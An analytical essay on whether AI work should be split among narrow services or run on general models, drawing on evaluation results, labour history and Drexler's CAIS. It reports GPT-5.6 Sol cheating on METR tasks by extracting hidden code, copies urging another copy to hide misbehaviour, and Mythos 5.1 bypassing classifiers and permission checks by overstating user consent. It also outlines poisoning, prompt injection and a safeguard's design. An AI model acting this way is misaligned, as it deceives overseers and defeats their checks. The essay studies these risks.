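METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate work containing code that revealed information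 about the hidden tests.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measure of what the model can do. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the results don't show that training on verifiable rewards caused the cheating. But they show that even a well-defined task with an automatic test can be hard to score reliably, so keeping a job narrow doesn't guarantee a good measure of performance.

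### Would narrow models be easier to score?

Narrow tasks are usually easier to score than broad ones, which is a good reason to use narrow tests. A developer can run those tests on a general model. A hospital, for example, can compare the model's scan readings with biopsy results and the model's bills with what insurers accept, then train the same weights on both sets of results.

A teacher has limited hours, so a bonus for one subject can lead her to spend less time on another. One copy of a model can read scans without reducing the time another spends preparing bills, unless the operator moves compute between them. The developer, not the model, also decides how much training each task gets. So most of Holmstrom and Milgrom's reason for giving identical workers different jobs doesn't apply to copies. A copy can still shift effort within a single task, for instance from accuracy to clarity,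 but splitting up the work doesn't prevent this when both are qualities of the same report.

Separate weights might help in one way, by keeping habits that a poor grader rewards from affecting other tasks. Such habits can evidently spread beyond the training tasks. The training questions in Wang and colleagues' experiment rarely asked about things that don't exist, yet training changed how the models answered such questions. If the hospital's billing score rewarded confident guesses, a model trained on it might start guessing about scans too. A separate billing model would still guess about bills, but the habit wouldn't affect how scans are read. A developer could test whether this matters in practice by training one model on both scores and two models on one score each, then comparing how well they read scans.

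Scoring each task separately can also miss failures in the job as a whole. Suppose one copy measures a tumor as 12 millimeters wide but reports only "12", and another copy reads this as centimeters and plans treatment accordingly. The measurement is correct and the plan suits a 12-centimeter tumor, so each copy may pass its own test even though the patient gets the wrong treatment.

Wang and Huang argue that such gaps multiply as systems get more tools. If a system has $T$ tools, and a share $s$ of all pairs affect each other, the number of things that can go right or wrong is at least

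$$T + s\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}.$$

When $s$ is 0.2, a system with 10 tools has 19 things to check, and one with 100 tools has 1,090. A developer who can run two checks per tool could cover everything in the small system but only 18% of the large one. Dividing the work among narrow services doesn't remove the pairs that need checking, because the services still have to pass results to one another.

The obvious remedy is to score the final outcome, such as whether the patient got the right treatment. If the score is the weighted total of everything the hospital cares about, training on it rewards improvement in every quality, and the information it leaves out doesn't matter to the hospital. So Wang and Huang seem to go too far when they object that one overall score leaves most qualities uncontrolled because it compresses them all into a single number. But such a score is hard to get, because outcomes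 can take months to appear and luck affects them. The developer also can't tell from a single score which copy made a mistake. The hospital will probably need task scores to find faults and an overall judgment to tell whether fixing them helped, much as the Pakistani managers judged more than test results.

### Graders and trainers that share a model

A developer often has one model grade another, and both may be built on the same pretrained model. Regulation raises a similar worry, since inspectors who come from an industry may go easy on it. Wang and colleagues tested this with graders and models from three families, each built on a different pretrained model. Graders rated answers from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations higher. But models didn't exploit related graders any more than unrelated ones during training. The share of empty gains differed by 0.002, with an interval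 from −0.10 to 0.10.

The quality of the grader made much more difference. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of 64 answers, without further training, the empty share fell from 0.42 with graders trained on 5,000 comparisons to 0.17 with graders trained on 80,000. Using the lower of two scores, from graders in different families, made the trained model worse. Judges preferred its answers to the starting model's 61% of the time, compared with 67% when it had trained with one grader.

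Checks by a better grader did help, especially when they were frequent. The researchers had the larger graders audit some of the answers during training and penalize score gains that didn't reflect better answers. Auditing 20% of answers with a small penalty raised the preference rate to 71%. Auditing 2% with a penalty ten times as large left it at 67%, partly because a few huge penalties made the training erratic.

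These were small models, and the related graders shared a pretrained starting point, not the same final weights. The results are therefore weak evidence about what happens when a model grades a copy of itself, where shared mistakes are a greater danger. Copies may also help each other get around a check. METR reports that OpenAI's own records of incidents with GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misbehavior. A hospital that uses copies as graders should at least prevent the copy being graded from sending messages to the graders.

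If the hospital's radiology and billing teams both keep training the same model, each to improve its own score, the billing team's training could make the model worse at reading scans without lowering any of the billing team's scores. This is called catastrophic forgetting. The hospital could give each team its own small add-on to the shared weights, which would make the model slightly more specialized. Or it could keep one model for both teams and have one person check both teams' scores before anyone uses a new version.

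## Is work divided to control the worker rather than to raise output?

In 1974 two American writers on the left, the economist Stephen Marglin and the editor Harry Braverman, suggested that employers divided work partly to gain power over the people doing it. If they were right, some human specialization was never meant to raise output, and that part is a poor guide to organizing copies of an AI.

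Marglin thought that merchants divided work so finely partly to make themselves necessary. He started with Smith's pins, pointing out that a family could save the time lost between tasks without anyone specializing. They could draw enough wire for thousands of pins, then straighten all of it, then cut it, and so on. If each operation took two days and each change of task took five minutes, they would lose about half a percent of their time. A family that made whole pins could also sell them to anyone, while people who only pointed wire had to deal with whoever supplied the wire and collected the pieces.

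These merchants ran the putting-out system, in which people worked at home on materials that a merchant gave them. The workers had lost control of the product but still chose when and how hard to work. According to Marglin, factories took that choice away too. The part of his article that Nichols (1980) reprinted in *Capital and Labour* describes factories that can't be explained by machines needing water or steam power, which is how economic historians usually explain the success of factories. Wool spinners used the same basic machine, the jenny, in factories as in cottages. Benjamin Gott, one of the first big spinners in Yorkshire, ran a factory for 25 years without powered spinning or weaving and seems to have made a satisfactory profit. Other owners put handlooms in sheds, in a few cases as many as 150 or 200, although this was never the main way of weaving cotton.

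Marglin's most striking case is the failure of John Wyatt and Lewis Paul, who had a spinning machine much like Richard Arkwright's decades before Arkwright made his fortune. One mill that used it in the 1740s had five machines and seldom enough workers for more than four. Its manager hung a handkerchief over each working machine as a prize for the girls who spun most. Marglin concluded that Arkwright succeeded because he was better at imposing discipline. But no model of the earlier machine survives, so we can't rule out that it simply worked less well.

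### Control, motive and output

Marglin makes three claims that are easy to mistake for one: dividing work gave employers control over workers, employers divided work for that reason, and dividing work didn't raise output.

Few people dispute that employers gained control, but the factory evidence is mostly about supervision, not specialization. A weaver in a shed did the same job on the same kind of loom as a weaver at home, except that someone was watching. So we can learn little from Gott's factory about why anyone would split weaving into smaller jobs.

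Peter Stubbs gathered scattered file-makers into workshops in Warrington because he wanted to supervise them, and the historian who studied his business found no compelling technical reason for the move. But an employer may want control because it raises output, so direct evidence that Stubbs wanted control doesn't rule out that he also wanted to raise output.

Whether output rose depends on whether it is measured per week or per day worked. Suppose a weaver working at home makes 10 yards of cloth a day, four days a week. In a shed, under a foreman, he makes 10 yards a day for six days. His weekly output rises from 40 yards to 60, but he is no more productive per day. Marglin accepted that discipline reduced employers' costs in this way, but denied that this made the factory technically superior, since the extra cloth came from extra work. The economic historian Gregory Clark later agreed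 that discipline worked mainly by increasing effort, but argued that workers in effect hired employers to make them work harder, because they wanted the higher earnings and couldn't make themselves work that hard alone.

The evidence on whether dividing tasks raises output is mixed. French pin workshops apparently did as well with all-rounders as with specialists, which fits Marglin's argument. But in Ford's assembly trials, specialists took about half as long per car as unspecialized workers, so a general claim that dividing work adds nothing is too strong. In *Knowledge and Power*, Marglin (1984) made the more cautious claim that detailed division of labor owed more to the control it gave employers than to efficiency gains that everyone shared.

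David Landes, one of the historians Marglin had criticized, replied in 1986 that Marglin had misread the history and that his thesis was essentially ideological. He also asked why, if bosses added nothing, workers didn't hire the machines and the expertise themselves and keep the profits. Marglin's partial answer was that a few merchants could dominate a local market and that the patent system favored people who could afford licenses. That may explain why owners earned more than workers, but it doesn't explain very well why owners would divide the work, since an owner who held all the local capital could also have profited from workers who made whole pins.

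### Cheap skill and separate planning

Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) extended the argument to the twentieth century. Braverman was especially interested in the engineer Frederick Taylor, who advised managers to study how skilled workers did their jobs, move the planning into an office and give the workers detailed instructions. Workers then carried out a plan they hadn't made and might not understand.

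Braverman connected this with Babbage's principle that an employer who divides a job pays for expensive skill only where it's needed, but he emphasized what happens to the skilled worker afterwards. Suppose a clerk handles every step of the hospital's billing, and replacing her would cost \$20,000 in training and mistakes. She can ask for up to \$20,000 more before the hospital would rather replace her. If the hospital splits her work into four jobs that anyone can learn in two days, and training each new clerk costs \$500, none of the clerks can ask for much more.

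He thought management did more than control workers. Shipbuilders and coach makers had to coordinate different trades, and someone had to schedule the work and keep the accounts.

Narrowing a job weakens the worker only if the narrow job is easy to learn. A radiologist's job is narrow, but she has strong bargaining power because the hospital can't replace her quickly. Becker and Murphy count this among the drawbacks of dividing work, since anyone who controls a necessary task can hold up the others. So an employer who wants control should prefer jobs that are easy to learn, but many human specialties are hard.

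### Bargaining with a copy

None of this gives an operator a reason to narrow a copy's job. If the hospital's billing copy stops working, the hospital starts another for the cost of the compute, however many skills the first one had. A copy also doesn't take days off once it has earned enough.

A hospital that runs everything on one company's model still depends on that company, much as it once depended on the irreplaceable clerk. It could protect itself by using a second provider, but only if that provider's model is general enough to take over the first one's work. If each model could do only half the hospital's jobs, both companies could use the hospital's dependence to demand better terms.

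Taylor's managers tried to take knowledge away from workers by separating planning from execution. AI teams often have a planner and an executor too, but when both are copies of the same model, the executor can plan just as well and lacks only the instructions or authority to do so. An operator who wants to limit the executor therefore has to restrict what it may do with its knowledge.

The operator may need such limits more than Taylor's managers did. A dishonest or gullible clerk can damage one office at the speed of one person, but a sentence that tricks the billing copy will probably trick the other thousand copies too.

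### The case for specialized non-human systems

*A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities*, by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, argues that people who dislike specialization are mostly thinking of human workers. Repetitive work bores people and can harm their health. The paper sees no reason to worry about this for algorithms, on the view that we have no moral duties towards them. (Not everyone treats that as settled, and Anthropic publishes assessments of its models' welfare.)

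El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a system general if outside users can ask it to do many tasks, and specialized if it offers only a few well-specified ones. By that definition, even a recommender with trillions of weights is specialized. Most of their case is therefore about services limited to a few tasks, although one argument concerns the weights.

That argument is about robustness. They say that models with more weights are harder to protect against data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data. For a rough picture, suppose each honest example pushes every one of $d$ weights up or down by about 1. The combined push has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, so a filter that removes unusually large pushes must allow at least that much. An attacker can put the whole length into one chosen weight. If 1% of examples are malicious, they move the average push on that weight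 by

$$0.01 \times \sqrt{d},$$

which is 0.02 when $d$ is 4 and 1 when $d$ is 10,000. (A filter that checked each weight separately would catch this crude attack, but the attacker could spread the push over several.) They add that general models learn from a wide mixture of web pages, where a malicious page is harder to spot, and that a longer context window gives attackers more room for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

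A restricted service inherits whatever went wrong in training, which is an argument for narrow weights. Part of that argument is about size, though, and a small general model would also have few weights. Only the point about mixed data favors narrowness itself. Size is also clearly not the only thing that matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model, the company's most capable, is also its most robust so far on an outside test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. That test doesn't cover poisoning or stolen training data, so those worries remain.

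The security argument comes from software engineering. Engineers divide a complex program into modules, each with a defined job, so that they can test and replace one without changing the rest. Much software relies on SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint, because it does only one thing and experts have studied it for decades.

A hospital can get part of this benefit from a restricted service. A copy that accepts only a scan and returns only a report is easier to test than a chatbot, whatever else its weights could do. But it is less predictable than SHA-256, because a neural network still turns the scans into reports. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also recommend having several different implementations of a module, in case one fails. Copies share the same flaws, so the hospital would need a different model, which need not be narrow.

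### Least privilege

Engineers also follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access its task needs. If someone hijacks a part, or it malfunctions, it can damage only what it can access.

Let $u$ be what a permission is worth to the hospital each year, $q$ the yearly chance that something goes badly wrong with the copy that holds it, and $d$ the extra damage the permission would then allow. The hospital should grant it when

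$$u > q\,d.$$

Suppose letting the billing copy send email saves \$3,000 a year, and $q$ is one in a thousand. If the copy can see only finished bills, a hijacker could send annoying messages and do perhaps \$10,000 of damage. The expected loss is \$10 a year, so the hospital should allow email. If the copy can also read every patient's record, the hijacker could email the records to himself, which might cost \$5 million. The expected loss is then \$5,000 a year, which exceeds the savings, so the hospital should not allow email.

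The hospital can keep most of the benefit by using two copies. One reads the records and prepares bills, and the other sends the bills but can't open a record. Dividing the work makes sense here even though the copies are equally skilled, because it is dangerous to give one copy both permissions when each is fairly harmless alone.

The division works only if the hospital controls what passes between the copies. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a module with few privileges can still do harm if the next one acts on its output unchecked. They cite research in which a language model that answered email automatically could spread a spam worm. Two copies of one model are especially vulnerable, since malicious text that works on the first will probably work on the second. The hospital could therefore let the first copy pass on only a patient number, an insurer code and an amount.

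Least privilege makes an AI less useful, and it is easy to underestimate how much. The hospital scanner's breakdowns, for example, made sense only to someone who connected the maintenance log with a canceled air-conditioning contract. A copy with access to the log alone could never have found this, and nobody would have thought to give it the contract, because nobody knew the task needed it. The paper advises that an AI model in use should typically have no access to the internet or to files. That would rule out most AI agents, whose value lies in searching the web and editing files.

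A copy's permissions also need to be enforced by something other than its good behavior. Anthropic found rare cases in its internal use where Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. In very rare cases it started helper agents with permission checks turned off. These made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task. But that rate still allows up to a hundred cases in a million completions, and a hospital that relies on separate permissions would want to know about each one.

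### Writing down what a system should do

El-Mhamdi and colleagues value specification just as much, meaning a precise statement of what a module does and what it can't safely do. An auditor can check the module against this statement. For ordinary programs, a specification can be exact enough for software to prove, before anyone runs the program, that the code meets it.

For learned systems this mostly isn't possible yet, and for some tasks it may never be. The European Union's AI Act is 144 pages long but still far from a formal specification. People also disagree about what they want, such as which posts a social network should remove. The paper proposes specifying who decides and how, as constitutions do for laws. One research project did this for food donations by giving donors, recipients, volunteers and the charity each a say in an algorithm that chose who got the food.

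A specification describes what a service should do, but gives little guidance on how general the model behind it should be. The hospital can specify the format of a scan report, the measurements it must include and the cases it must send to a person, and then test a general model against that specification. Using a narrower model wouldn't make "a good report" any easier to define. The paper also warns against dividing tasks too finely, since a tool that fits one setting too closely may be useless when the setting changes.

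### One model with two sets of permissions

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released one model, with identical weights, under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.1 only to people and organizations Anthropic has vetted. Fable has extra safeguards against dangerous uses in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, some of which Anthropic relaxed in Mythos. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that only certain US organizations could use Mythos at first.

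The cybersecurity safeguard starts with a simple detector that looks at the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags anything that seems related to hacking. A second AI model then examines each flagged conversation, and the two verdicts together determine whether to block it. On most of Anthropic's products, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. As a result, Fable is about as good at hacking tasks as Opus 4.8. With safeguards off, the same weights produced a working attack in 245 of 250 trials against an old version of Firefox's JavaScript engine, tested without some of the browser's usual defenses.

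Restricting the service was probably much easier than training a second model that can't hack. Finding a flaw in a program draws on the same knowledge as writing the program well, so a developer who removed one skill might damage the other. Restriction also lets Anthropic change a customer's access without retraining the model. But the model still has the ability. Anthropic says that getting past the safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible, and anyone who stole the weights could run them without safeguards. Stolen weights would be less dangerous if the model had never learned the skill, which may be the best argument for narrow weights where the most dangerous abilities are concerned.

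Anthropic says it chose a wide safety margin and that Fable will block some harmless uses, though fewer than its predecessor did at launch. Suppose the hospital's security staff want to know whether an outsider could break into the scanners. They can ask Fable to look for flaws in the scanners' source code, which Anthropic allows at every level of access. But if they ask for a working attack to prove a flaw is serious, they will probably get Opus 4.8 instead.

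Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. It runs on Mythos 5.1, and any company on the Claude Enterprise plan can use it. These customers may be unable to use Mythos directly, but they can still benefit from its skill through a product that does one job. Claude Security is a specialized service in the sense that El-Mhamdi and colleagues use, but it runs on about the most general weights Anthropic has.

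### Who gains from a restriction

When a hospital limits its own copies, it bears most of the loss in usefulness and gets much of the safety benefit, so it has fair reason to balance the two well, though it may still care too little about harm to patients. When a provider restricts a model for everyone, the provider makes the decision, but its customers lose the harmless uses and the public gains the protection.

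The hacking safeguard seems to benefit the public, given what the weights can do without it. But providers can also gain from restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the June version, Fable 5, passed risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, along with certain requests about distilling the model. Distillation would let a rival train a cheaper model on Fable's answers. Blocking it protects Anthropic's business and may also protect the public, because the rival's model might have the dangerous skills without the safeguards. Both motives lead to the same rule, so the rule alone doesn't show which mattered more.

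*Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, said that the June release limited what users could do "in an unprecedented way". Vetted organizations get abilities that their competitors don't, and the company that sells the model chooses whom to vet. If an outside body could see the blocked requests, or hear appeals from people who were refused, it would be easier to tell whether the limits are meant to protect people or to give someone an advantage.

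Generality can also serve a provider's interests. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say that large companies lobbied until the AI Act restricted some specialized models more than general ones. They compare this to letting a family doctor operate on eyes more freely than an eye surgeon. They also point to the 2023 break-in at Microsoft's cloud email service, which compromised several US institutions and may have put all of Microsoft's customers at risk. A thousand narrow services that all ran on one company's model would face the same danger, even if their operators had carefully limited what each could do.

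## What does this imply for the picture of many narrow AI services?

Drexler gave several arguments for comprehensive AI services (CAIS) in 2019. Some depend on each worker having to learn each skill separately, so they are weaker for AI that can be copied. Others come from engineering practice and would hold even if people had never specialized.

### What Drexler's case rests on

Section 38 of Drexler's report relies most on the human division of labor. It mentions Adam Smith's example of pin-making and then modern companies, where different people learn organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations at the same time. Drexler says people have to divide the learning because they learn slowly and there is so much to know, and that analogous considerations apply to machine learning.

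But one model can learn many subjects at once. Thousands of chips can process chemistry and finance side by side and combine the results in one set of weights. Drexler knew that AI systems could share knowledge by copying models, which a table in section 5.5 contrasts with human teaching and imitation. In section 38, he doesn't consider how copying affects the argument from learning.

Drexler's argument in section 38.4 doesn't depend on human limits. A chemist's daily work has little to do with a financial manager's, so merging the two jobs would bring little benefit. That is a good reason to give them separate contexts, but both could still run on the same weights. In section 38.5, Drexler doubted that a single system could generalize across all human knowledge, and found it hard to imagine what that would mean. General language models have since made this the weakest part of his case.

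Drexler's argument from research and development is stronger. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate the tasks that make up AI research, so AI can speed up its own improvement without any system rewriting itself. He expected developers to keep building AI as companies build other products. They would develop and test a system, release a fixed version, gather experience from all the units in use and then release an upgrade. His example was self-driving cars, where a central developer can learn from millions of miles of driving a day.

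Copying strengthens this argument, because every copy of a fixed version has the weights that the developer tested. Continual learning could weaken it, because if the hospital's copies changed their weights at work, the model reading scans in December would differ from the one that passed the tests in January.

The safety argument, in section 12, also comes from engineering. Developers can test components separately, limit what information each one gets, and have some systems criticize others' proposals. Drexler didn't think these measures alone would make AI safe. He wrote in section 12.10 that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, that good services would make dangerous agents easier to build, and that someone will probably build such agents unless others actively prevent it. He adds in section 14 that services could help people with bad intentions, or interact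 in ways that amount to an agent nobody designed.

### Matching tasks to services

If general ability comes from a collection of services, something has to choose the right service for each task. Section 39 suggests describing tasks and services as lists of numbers, called embeddings, and sending each task to the service whose list is most similar. One common measure of similarity between a task $q$ and a service $k$ is

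$$\frac{q \cdot k}{|q|\,|k|}.$$

In a simple example with two numbers, the first could stand for how much a task involves images and the second for how much it involves money. A scan reader is (1, 0) and a billing service is (0, 1). A task at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.8 to the scan reader and 0.6 to the billing service, so it goes to the scan reader. Real embeddings have tens to thousands of numbers, and programs can search more than ten million embeddings in milliseconds.

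Drexler pictures the services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks. When a task falls in a gap, a development service adapts an existing system or builds a new one. He thought this made it less urgent to broaden any single model, because many small tiles can cover as much of the space as a large one.

A narrow model that is easy to find may still be hard to make. If the hospital starts treating patients who speak a new language, a collection of narrow models may need new training, whereas a general model that already knows the language needs only a new instruction. A general model covers many tasks, and copying it lets any number of services use it at the same time.

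### The analogy with an economy

CAIS can also be compared to an economy. A family business buys smartphones instead of making its own, and an AI service that needs a translation would likewise get it from a translation service. People are the final customers, so their relationship to AI services is more like that of consumers to producers than that of an employer to a single powerful employee.

The analogy covers more than specialization. When an economy invests part of its output in research, later output grows faster, and AI services that develop better AI services would have a similar effect. Monitoring and auditing services would do some of the work of regulators. Companies that profit from manipulating their customers could also have AI counterparts that make products addictive.

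But there are also economies of scope, where making several products together costs less than making them separately. A petrol station can sell snacks cheaply because it already has the building and the staff. In the human economy these savings run out well before one company makes everything, partly because large organizations are hard to coordinate. In AI training they seem to go much further, as in Barnett's example of one expensive general model and many cheap adaptations.

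So the analogy supports the idea of many services better than the idea of many models. It would fit current AI more closely if a few staffing agencies supplied workers to nearly every firm, and each agency's workers were all clones of one person. Those firms could still specialize, compete and trade with one another.

### Would services merge into one agent?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed CAIS with Drexler over several months and then wrote *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do nearly everything better than people. But he thought powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, while weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

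One of his reasons is that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to hold an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, using conversations, essays and background knowledge. He didn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote about them. He accepted that an advanced AI might have modules, but he objected to requiring people to specify each module's job, because systems that learn their own internal structure often do better.

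The hospital's broken scanner supports Ngo's point, since the answer depended on connecting details that separate helpers had left out of their summaries. But a service doesn't have to be as small as one helper's task. One copy could read all the files and write the whole recommendation, and the hospital could still limit its task to that scanner and its time to one morning. Ngo's point is therefore a stronger objection to dividing work too finely than to limiting the scope and time of a whole job.

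Ngo also argued that people use mostly the same mental faculties for different tasks. If AI services need similar faculties too, unifying them in one entity would be more efficient, especially if that entity picks up new tasks quickly. He thought the result would be the kind of general AI that people usually worry about, rather than a service.

This was a good prediction about weights, since the same language models now write code, answer legal questions and read medical records. But the copies don't necessarily form one agent with one goal. A billing copy and a scheduling copy can have all the same abilities but different instructions, memories and permissions, and each can stop when its job is done. They also share whatever tendencies training gave them, and those might matter a great deal if they were bad.

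Ngo's hardest objection to answer is about the system that coordinates the other services. To combine services for any new task, it would need broad knowledge and good planning, and it might have to follow a plan for months or years. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them. Ngo expected Drexler to reply that the coordinator could itself consist of bounded services. In that case, the disagreement is about how well a divided coordinator would perform compared with a unified one.

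A time limit would help with some tasks. A service that must deliver a staff schedule by noon gains little from acquiring power it could use only next year. Running a company is a harder case, because a good decision about a new factory can depend on events ten years away. A human chief executive could use AI advice as a driver uses a navigation app, following most of it but checking for obvious mistakes. But if she can no longer improve on the advice, her main role is to stop the system in an emergency. Ngo expected competition to remove people like her and leave a system with an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. He reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

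Ngo thought research should focus on unified agents even if services came first, because agents were the greater danger and would eventually overtake services. He pointed out that cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths removes only 4.5. But his conclusion depends on the two starting risks, which nobody can measure. Early work on services might also reduce the risk from agents, since Drexler expected advanced services to help people monitor and contain agents.

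Ngo still disagreed with the modular picture later. When the writer Scott Alexander compared Ngo's views to Drexler's, Ngo replied with a correction, saying that he expected unified AI systems that aren't modular. His comment is reprinted in *Open Thread 208* on Alexander's blog.

### What Drexler changed after language models

Drexler revisited his 2019 report in 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. He said he had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, but that language models showed how one general technology could provide many. He concluded that general ability makes specialized roles easier to fill, because developers can adapt a broad model to a task with further training or just a prompt.

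This substantially changes the part of CAIS about models. Drexler also conceded that language models had significantly but not decisively weakened his claim that building general ability into one system would add needless complexity. General agents now seemed easier to build than he had expected, and he thought someone would probably build them. It worried him that a model able to imitate many kinds of people could also act out the worst AI behavior people had imagined.

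He had expected AI to need human-like experience of acting in the world to gain broad knowledge, and he became less worried when language models gained much of that knowledge from text. He still saw no persuasive argument that powerful unified agents were more valuable or safer than equally capable systems of task-focused agents.

In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler describes advanced AI as a resource that people can organize the way they organize large projects. Several models propose competing plans, and others look for flaws. People choose a plan, specialized systems carry out limited tasks with fixed budgets, and other systems check the results. He argues that this structure could let people trust the outcome even if they couldn't trust every component.

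The essay says that systems with several components have become dominant and that models now fill thousands of different roles. It mostly asserts the first claim, citing a 2024 article, and both claims could be true without many different models. For example, one general model with a search tool, a database and a second copy of itself as critic is a system with several components. Drexler still expects diverse models, but his case now depends much more on how people arrange the work than on how narrowly developers train each model.

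### Models and services in late 2026

There can be far more AI services than models. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and Claude Security all run on the same weights, and products such as Google's MedGemma are adapted from a general model. Developers still use separate narrow models where the data or the job is unusual, as with protein structures and product recommendations. These examples don't show how common each arrangement is across the market, and counting products wouldn't show how many independent models they run on.

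Barnett expected the high cost of training to limit leading general models to a few developers. He thought a company that trained with a hundredth of the leader's compute would have almost no customers. The gap between the best and the tenth-best model in public ratings has been narrowing, which suggests that more models may stay useful than he expected. But even ten good general models would be far fewer than the services that could run on them.

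### Three versions of the picture

Copying weakens the version of CAIS with *many narrow models* the most. It removes the need for each worker to learn separately, and shared training makes it wasteful to train a model from scratch for every task. Running costs still favor some narrow models. In Barnett's example, a translator might work acceptably with far less compute than an AI chief executive, whose job could draw on almost any kind of knowledge. A developer can therefore adapt a general model to translation and then shrink it. According to *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, Drexler now thinks coordinated small models could outcompete large ones on narrow tasks. If that happens widely, the version with many narrow models will look better than it does today, though many of the small models may still be derived from a few large ones.

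The version with *many roles on a few general models* fits current language-model products best. Copying weakens the case for giving each role a permanent specialist, since an operator can move a copy from billing to scans by changing its context. The team experiments also give little reason to think that a job title alone improves a copy's work. Separate roles still make sense when jobs have to run at the same time, when one copy must not see another's answer, or when each client's records must stay private. The number of roles can then rise and fall with the day's work, unlike the number of human departments in a hospital.

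Copying weakens the version with *many restricted services* least, because the reasons for limiting a worker's permissions don't depend on what the worker has time to learn. Copying may even strengthen those reasons, since a trick that works on one copy can work on a thousand. This version is also closest to Drexler's translation service, which has broad knowledge but only one job. Its main weakness is the competition that Ngo described. If an assistant with access to every file is much more useful than five assistants with access to one file each, customers may choose the first and accept the risk. Restricted services will last where customers or providers value the limits more than the lost convenience, or where the law requires the limits.

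### One flaw in many services

Services built on the same base model can share a flaw. Suppose the model sometimes reads 3/4 as March 4 when a hospital means April 3. The hospital's appointment, prescription and billing services could all make that mistake, and a backup service built on the same model might confirm it.

Suppose the hospital uses 20 services, and each base model has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw that affects every service built on it. With 20 independent models, the hospital should expect one flawed service on average, and the chance of having at least one is

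$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

With one shared model, the average number of flawed services is still one, but there is a 95% chance that no service has the flaw and a 5% chance that all 20 have it. Sharing a model makes the services fail together, which is much worse if the hospital can cope without one service but not without 20.

On the other hand, experts can examine one model far more thoroughly than they can examine 20. Suppose the hospital can pay for 20 months of expert testing, and each month spent on a flawed model has a 20% chance of finding the flaw. If the experts spend all 20 months on one model, they have about a 1% chance of missing its flaw ($0.8^{20}$). If they spend one month on each of 20 models, they have an 80% chance of missing each flaw. If the developers fix everything the experts find, the average number of flawed services falls to about 0.01 with the shared model,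 but only to 0.8 with separate ones.

That calculation is optimistic because it treats each month of testing as a fresh chance to find a flaw. If a tenth of the flaws can't be detected by any available test, there is about a 1 in 180 chance that all 20 services on the shared model have an undetected flaw. The average number of flawed services is still much lower with the shared model, at 0.11 compared with 0.82 for separate models. Fixing the base model doesn't repair every service at once, because companies that adapted an earlier version have to rebuild or patch their own. Tests of the base model also don't cover the tools and permissions that each service adds later.

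Shared ancestry also weakens one of Drexler's safety arguments. In section 12.8 he says independent checks require diverse systems. He contrasts CAIS with a picture of general AI in which agents become so similar, through shared knowledge and objectives, that having several adds little protection. Services built on one set of weights have some of the same problem. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he relies on opposing roles, diverse training and limits on communication to keep components from colluding. An operator can give copies of one model opposing roles and limit their communication, but the copies all have the same training.

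A hospital could compromise by running most of its services on one well-examined model and having another developer's model check the decisions where a shared mistake would do the most harm. The two models still might not be fully independent, because their developers may have trained them on many of the same web pages, including text that other AI models wrote.
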